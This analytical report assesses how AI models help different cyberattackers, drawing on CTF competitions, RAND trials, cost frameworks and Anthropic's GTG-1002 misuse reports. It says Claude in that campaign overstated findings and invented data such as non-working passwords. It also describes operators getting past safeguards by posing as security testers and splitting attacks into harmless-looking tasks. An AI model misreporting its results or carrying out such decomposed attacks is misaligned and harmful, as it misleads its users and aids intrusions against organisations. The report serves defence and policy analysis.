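The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, and the computation cost less than $100. Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

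Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts, more than the model's reasoning, often limited what a team could solve, and the chat records support this. Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the median participant returned its output 23 seconds later, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. The challenges' author, who reviewed some of the records, thought these users were relaying commands and output between the AI and the computer without judging the steps themselves.

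Such a user adds little besides delay, so it is unsurprising that an agent with the same model did better. But human prompting is the main obstacle only when the model is strong and the agent's tools are good. With Sonnet 4.5, the Cybench agent solved only three challenges, partly because its fixed set of tools couldn't handle interactive tasks. With Haiku 3.5, no system solved more than three.

Participants who reported more experience with AI used deliberate prompting techniques in 66% of cases and succeeded at 62% of their tasks. Those with little experience used them in 23% of cases and succeeded at 27%. The least successful teams often submitted the same challenge repeatedly in one conversation without adding anything, and succeeded only 13% of the time. Each new attempt began with the failed ones still in the conversation, whereas Heelan's runs on the Linux kernel were separate.

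Refusals also depended on the user. Participants with little AI experience received 91% of them, including one who had asked the assistant outright for a target's social security number. Clumsy wording may also have caused some of the refusals in RAND's trial. If so, more practised users would have lost less time to them.

AI experience appeared to make up for missing security knowledge. Among participants who knew little about CTF subjects but had used AI a lot, 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one or none. The knowledge explanation predicts this, since a model can supply the facts a player lacks. However, the 91% could be 10 of only 11 people. The study also measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the comparison doesn't separate skill at prompting from practice at security challenges.

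Security knowledge still helped the strongest players. They told the assistant what they suspected and what they had noticed, such as a delay in a server's replies that looked deliberate. Players without that knowledge tended to pursue a wrong idea for a long time. One participant with no security experience solved several challenges and finished second among the complete beginners by asking the assistant to explain things and then using the explanations to set it new tasks. This participant said afterwards that the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

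A model can't easily fill that gap on request, because a person has to know roughly what is missing to ask for it. This may be why chatbots helped RAND's novices so little on the later steps, although the trial didn't test the idea. An agent avoids the problem by deciding for itself what to look up or test next.

The study does not measure uplift, because the human teams had access to AI and there was no control group without it. The comparison between people and agents is also inexact, since the agents' repeated attempts and spending limits had no exact counterpart among the students. A trial that gave some novices web search, some a chatbot and some an agent running on the same model as the chatbot would measure the agent's effect directly.

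### When an expert helps the agent

Human help can still improve a strong agent's results. After the competition, Tang and colleagues asked the proprietary agent's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed, where they saw fit. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and would have put it in first place.

One of these challenges was a program that needed a graphical display, which the agent's machine didn't have. The agent had spent its whole budget trying to run the program. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the program, after which the agent did the remaining work itself.

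Only part of this help was security knowledge. The expert mainly recognised a dead end and removed an obstacle outside the agent's control. That favours the view that agents lack judgement about when to change course more than they lack facts. But the developers knew which challenges the agent had failed and had extra time to work on them, so the new score isn't comparable with the students' scores.

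### Whether the help lasts

Uplift usually describes what people can do while they have AI. Someone who learns from it might also become a better attacker even when not using it. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) offers some evidence on this from six years of the academy's student competitions. New entrants are arriving better prepared than before. But students who returned to compete after AI tools became widespread improved at close to half the rate of those who returned earlier, even after the analysts adjusted for time on the platform.

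This suggests that AI helps people start and then slows their learning, which would fit RAND's finding about early steps. But nobody assigned the students to use AI or do without it, so the result could also reflect where they started. New entrants who already use AI will look well prepared, and people who start with higher scores have less room to improve.

### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison between teams with and without AI comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 offered 36 challenges in nine subjects over 72 hours. According to the company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

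The company also compared teams at the same relative rank, matching the top 5% of AI teams with the top 5% of human teams.

| Teams compared | AI teams in the group (approximate) | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 30 | 2.84 times | not stated |
| Top 10% | 12 | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
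| Top 5% | 6 | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box calculated its headline figure of 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This method gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 6% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 6. Their average is 4, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.2 times as high.

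Of the 958 human teams, 517 made an attempt but solved nothing. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the larger figure therefore comes from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may have been casual entrants who soon lost interest.

These ratios don't measure uplift, because the teams were not alike to begin with. NeuroGrid had a separate contest for AI agents, with its own prizes. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering it with BoxPwnr, a hacking agent that had already taken part in the company's challenges, and finishing fifth. BoxPwnr ran on six machines at once. 0ca says he supervised the agents by starting them, watching for when they stopped and prompting them to try again, though he worked more interactively on five of the challenges.

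People who build hacking agents and enter them in a competition differ from ordinary players who are given AI. Entries such as 0ca's are also better evidence of what agents can do nearly unaided than of how much AI helps a person. The company calls its AI entrants "AI-augmented teams" with people in the loop, but the people on some of these teams did very little.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, which 0ca lists as one in blockchain and two in exploiting compiled programs. The company interprets such failures as a lack of creativity, but agents also fail at these tasks because their tools are poor. 0ca thought verbose output from a debugging tool was part of the problem.

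Hack The Box has a commercial interest in its report's conclusions. The report urges security chiefs to train their staff in both security and the use of AI agents, and the company sells that training. The raw counts are still useful, but the advice goes beyond the data. For example, the report warns of a "productivity illusion" among junior staff who can't check an AI's work, but its figures cover which challenges teams solved and how fast, and don't measure how well anyone checked.

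### Whether strong or weak teams gained more

In NeuroGrid, AI's relative advantage in the number of challenges solved was larger among lower-ranked teams, while its advantage in speed was larger among top teams. Accounts of the event seem to contradict one another because they emphasize different parts of these results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* emphasizes the gains in challenges solved among lower-ranked teams, while SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) and the company's own NeuroGrid press release emphasize the benefit to top teams.

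Ratios and differences can also rank the same results in opposite orders. On the "very easy" challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 points and a ratio of 2.2. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller difference of 14.2 points but a larger ratio of 3.4. A team that already solves most challenges can't triple its total, so ratios tend to be smaller for the strongest teams even if AI helps everyone equally.

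Reports of speed conflict. Hack The Box reports that among all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security says they were marginally slower on average. SecurityBrief adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because their agents got stuck in loops. The sources may have calculated their averages differently. Hack The Box's report uses the median time for each challenge and cautions against judging speed from aggregate totals.

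Solve times in a competition also depend on decisions that have nothing to do with skill. To save money, 0ca began with a free model and moved gradually to expensive ones. He first used OpenAI's Codex on the last day, when it solved four more challenges. A team with more money and the same agents would have recorded much faster solve times.

RAND's trial suggests that novices gain more in both completion and speed, but its differences are too uncertain to outweigh NeuroGrid's, and its participants had chatbots. In Tang and colleagues' competition, the players with the most security and AI experience scored highest, but they would probably have scored well without AI too, so their scores don't show that they gained the most from it. Comparing gains requires knowing how each kind of player does without AI, and only RAND randomly assigned people to find out.

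In a later competition, skill and the use of AI went together closely. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had an AI agent, although only 54 teams in the whole event had registered one. Agents held 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Strong teams may simply have been the first to adopt agents, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high rankings.

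## Which attackers gain, and what still limits them

The trials and competitions measured students, volunteers and hobbyists. Criminals and state agencies have different skills, budgets and aims, so the same model may help some attackers much more than others.

### What different attackers lack

Novices lack both knowledge and skill. RAND's trial and its later retest with agents suggested that a chatbot may help them start an attack, while an agent could carry out an entire attack on a weakly protected target.

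Criminal groups usually have some skilled members, but those members have too little time. They can use a knowledgeable model to attack products they have never worked on, and capable agents to attack many more victims without recruiting anyone. Independent experts need a model's knowledge mainly outside their own speciality, but they could also have agents work on several targets while they concentrate on one.

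State agencies' gains are harder to judge. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that states already have all the resources they need, so the models of that time would add little to their most sophisticated attacks. But even a state has a limited number of excellent specialists, a limit that Irregular calls "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. Expert intruders pose little risk to a software company with 50 employees, mainly because they have more valuable targets. Agents that can do expert work would ease the shortage for states as well as for criminals.

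The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, adds that a state with enough computing power could search for zero-days in a particular target's software on demand, instead of stockpiling them. The same progress could also make the flaws that states keep secret less valuable, because other people could find them independently.

| Attacker | What is scarce | Likely gain if models mainly supply knowledge | Likely gain if models also plan and act |
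|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Knowledge and skill | A start on attacks they mostly can't finish | Complete attacks on weakly protected targets |
| Criminal groups | Skilled labour | Attacks on unfamiliar products | Many more victims, including small ones |
| Independent experts | Time | Help outside their speciality | Work on several targets at once |
| State agencies | Time of the best specialists | Little | More operations at once, and zero-days on demand |

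### Where an attack costs most

In Google DeepMind's framework, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the money, time or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. They therefore look for the stages that hold attackers back and test whether a model reduces what those stages require.

They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of breaches. From these they derived seven typical attacks: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting messages between two parties, two common kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that use zero-days. They chose attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, the selection can't be used to estimate what share of all attacks AI affects.

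Ten of Google's offensive-security experts then estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the Equifax breach. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The team counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
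|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 of 13 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 of 13 |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save on any one stage. If AI made weaponization free, an average-cost attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were free too, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. A well-funded attacker's costs would collapse only if nearly every stage became cheaper. An agent that works through the whole attack is more likely to achieve this than a chatbot that advises on part of it.

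The calculation is different for someone who can't complete one of the stages at all. A novice who can't prepare a harmful program can't carry out the attack, however easy the other stages are, so help with that stage alone could make the attack possible. The 13 attacks are also exceptional, since the team chose them for their enormous impact. A criminal who uses a published exploit on an unpatched server puts far less effort into weaponization.

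To test a model on the bottlenecks, the team used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs that covered exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run 30 commands per challenge, solved 11: six of the ten in the two easiest groups, four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hardest.

The model's success rate was 40% for staying hidden, 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that staying hidden was easier because it required fewer long sequences of error-free commands. The model often failed because it made small syntax errors or kept trying minor variations of a generic strategy.

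Researchers who tested Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities. Their scores are out of date because that model was far weaker than the models of 2026, but their method still helps explain why a high score on one skill may barely change the cost of an attack.

### Attacks on many small targets

Carlini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to criminals who attack for money. Such an attacker can put a lot of effort into one valuable target or use the same simple attack on millions of people. Tailoring an attack to each of a million victims has always taken too much skilled labour. They express the value of an attack as:

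value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have had little reason to target the smaller program. Models could change this by reducing the cost of finding and exploiting its flaws. They could also increase the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware encrypts everyone's files and demands payment, whereas a model could read the files and work out what each victim would pay most to keep private.

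The researchers tested the first possibility on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported vulnerabilities in 54 of them. They checked these reports by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per high-severity flaw, not counting the time spent checking. The researchers judged that this was not yet profitable, because even companies with millions of users pay only about $500 on average for a report of a similar flaw.

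One test of tailored extortion used a public collection of emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to describe everyone each employee wrote to, and it correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. Analysing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. The emails had been public for about two decades, so the model's training data may have included accounts of them.

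A model may be useful to attackers without matching an expert. Carlini and colleagues reason that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. But that assumes a failed attempt doesn't hurt the attacker in any other way, which isn't true of the live intrusions Heelan described.

A toy calculation shows how a less reliable attacker can be more profitable. Suppose a gang makes n attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability p, and each success brings in g. The gang's expected profit is n × (p × g − c).

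| Invented figures | Skilled person | Agent | Agent, with $3,000 of further costs per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $500 | $20 | $20 |
| Success rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Net gain per success | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit | −$300,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The agent succeeds less than half as often as the person, but it makes a profit while the person makes a large loss. An attack is profitable when its success rate p is greater than c/g, which is 12.5% for the person and only 0.5% for the agent. The last column adds the cost of paying people to negotiate with each victim and launder the money, which eliminates the agent's profit. Defences that reduced the agent's success rate from 2% to 0.5% would also eliminate it.

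### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a detailed account of how attackers have used an agent. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

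The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude Code then mapped the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence agency. People decided whether to go ahead with an exploit, use stolen passwords or take particular data.

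Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, which ran from scanning a target to exploring its internal services, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure the amount of work the model did, not its difficulty. People still chose the targets and made the riskiest decisions, and the group had built the software that coordinated the model. The campaign is therefore evidence that a capable group can save a lot of labour, but not that a novice could have done the same.

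The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools for tasks such as scanning networks and cracking passwords. Most of its own development work went into connecting these tools to the model. This supports the weak form of the thesis, because familiar tools and techniques were apparently enough to break into some valuable targets.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers whose accounts Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques. Dozens of attackers rated medium risk used about as many, and some low-risk attackers used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its agent could link the techniques into a whole operation and decide what to do next. This counts against the strong form, since many attackers had access to a similar range of techniques and did much less with them.

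Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* objects that the company released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. It also calls the campaign's success limited and its methods unsurprising. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers accused the company of exaggerating or inventing the incident.

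Without those traces, outsiders can't verify the 80% to 90% estimate or Anthropic's attribution of the campaign to China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it recommends in the same account that security teams use AI for defence. But it also reported errors and that few intrusions succeeded, which makes the account more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have had reason to leave these out.

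### Later cases and the role of skill

Some later cases suggest that criminals and states have both gained. According to IAPS, a single attacker used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and compromised hundreds of internal servers in under two months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

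The same publication describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified the malware until it went undetected. The group already had custom tools and experienced operators, so it seems to have gained speed more than knowledge. Carlini and colleagues had expected states to gain little from the models of early 2025, but by 2026 at least one state-linked group had apparently found a use for agents in its ordinary work.

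Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and some evidence supports this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written, and CyberScoop mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to develop exploits on a large scale. But nobody knows what the people in these cases would have achieved without AI. Students who run such an operation may be very skilled, and ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable, and cautions that they are not typical.

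Guru and colleagues examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each attacker a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation), so skilled attackers were not much more likely to receive high scores. However, the score measures how worrying a case was, not how much AI improved the attacker's results, so it can't show who gained most.

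Most of these attackers used AI for preparation. Of the 832, 69% used it to develop tools, usually malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. Models may be more useful where attackers can retry in private, or most of the attackers may never have got into a network. The share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

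### Limits outside the model

An attacker also needs facts that a model can't learn from public training data. To steal from a company, it helps to know which employee approves payments, which old server nobody monitors and how the company's own software works. The attacker has to find these facts on the target, ask an insider or buy stolen information. The Russian group, for example, spent several days analysing a stolen drone vision system to learn about its design and suppliers. Better reasoning can speed up such work, but someone first has to obtain the material.

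Avoiding detection depends partly on knowing how security products work. The Russian group's agents could test malware against known products as often as they liked, so they could solve part of the problem by trial and error, without alerting a target. They could not practise against a human security team, whose reactions they would discover only during the attack. An intruder facing such a team must judge when to act and when to wait, and none of the simulated networks described earlier tested that judgement.

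Attackers also need servers, internet addresses and accounts that investigators can't easily trace to them. The Russian group automated much of this work, including the registration of addresses for its phishing emails, so part of the obstacle is labour that agents can reduce. The company that runs a model can also cut attackers off. GTG-1002 lost its accounts once Anthropic noticed the campaign. One ShinyHunters affiliate avoided this for about three weeks by using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Attackers can also run open-weight models, which no company can shut off, but these have lagged behind the best closed models on long attacks.

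An attacker who knows how to stay anonymous may still fail to do so. Another ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated operation to collect passwords but exposed the address of one of its servers. Advice on avoiding that mistake is easy to find, so the cause was probably poor execution or carelessness.

Finally, criminals have to turn access into money. They need a victim who will pay or a buyer for the data, and then a way to receive payment without getting caught. A model can sort the data and write the demands, but it can't make a victim pay or a buyer trust the seller. Carlini and colleagues consider this step relatively easy for ransomware, because criminals already have tools for it. It may be harder for tailored blackmail of thousands of people, each of whom might negotiate, refuse or call the police. Spies don't have to sell what they steal, but they still need people who can judge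 and use it.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models on their own systems, where they can retry without setting off an alarm that ends the work. They also have much of the private knowledge that attackers lack, such as source code, network plans and records of past faults. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually finds five to ten flaws a month in its products. Using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it found 75, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, but that share fell after the company gave the models more information about its systems.

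Early users of these models also found that they worked best alongside experienced security researchers, who could tell real vulnerabilities from false ones. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product chief, told Axios that hostile hackers would not have the same difficulty learning to use the models, because they already understand how attacks work. His point applies more to experts and criminal groups than to novices, who may still be limited by their lack of expertise.

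IAPS expects automated testing to help organisations that can't afford human penetration testers. An agent could look for insecure settings and known flaws every week instead of once a year. In principle, this gives a small company expert work at a low price, which is part of what attackers gain.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial systems, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Many said they lacked staff or feared interrupting operations. More discoveries mean more patches for such organisations to install, which attackers can also study.

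Attackers also seem to be exploiting disclosed flaws sooner. IAPS cites figures that put the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the change. If they group flaws by date of disclosure, the 2026 average can include only flaws that attackers exploited within a few months, while the 2018 average also includes flaws that took them years to exploit. The trend also began before models could write exploits, so AI can't explain all of it.

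Large technology companies are best placed to benefit, because they have early access to the strongest models and staff who can act on the results. IAPS notes that most of the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, are large technology companies, and that the main makers of industrial control equipment appear to be missing. Irregular adds that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point while a defender has to protect everything. It mostly recommends long-established practices, such as separating permissions so that one stolen password doesn't open the whole network. These measures work against both known and unknown flaws, and a hospital that can't shut down its systems to install a patch can still use some of them.
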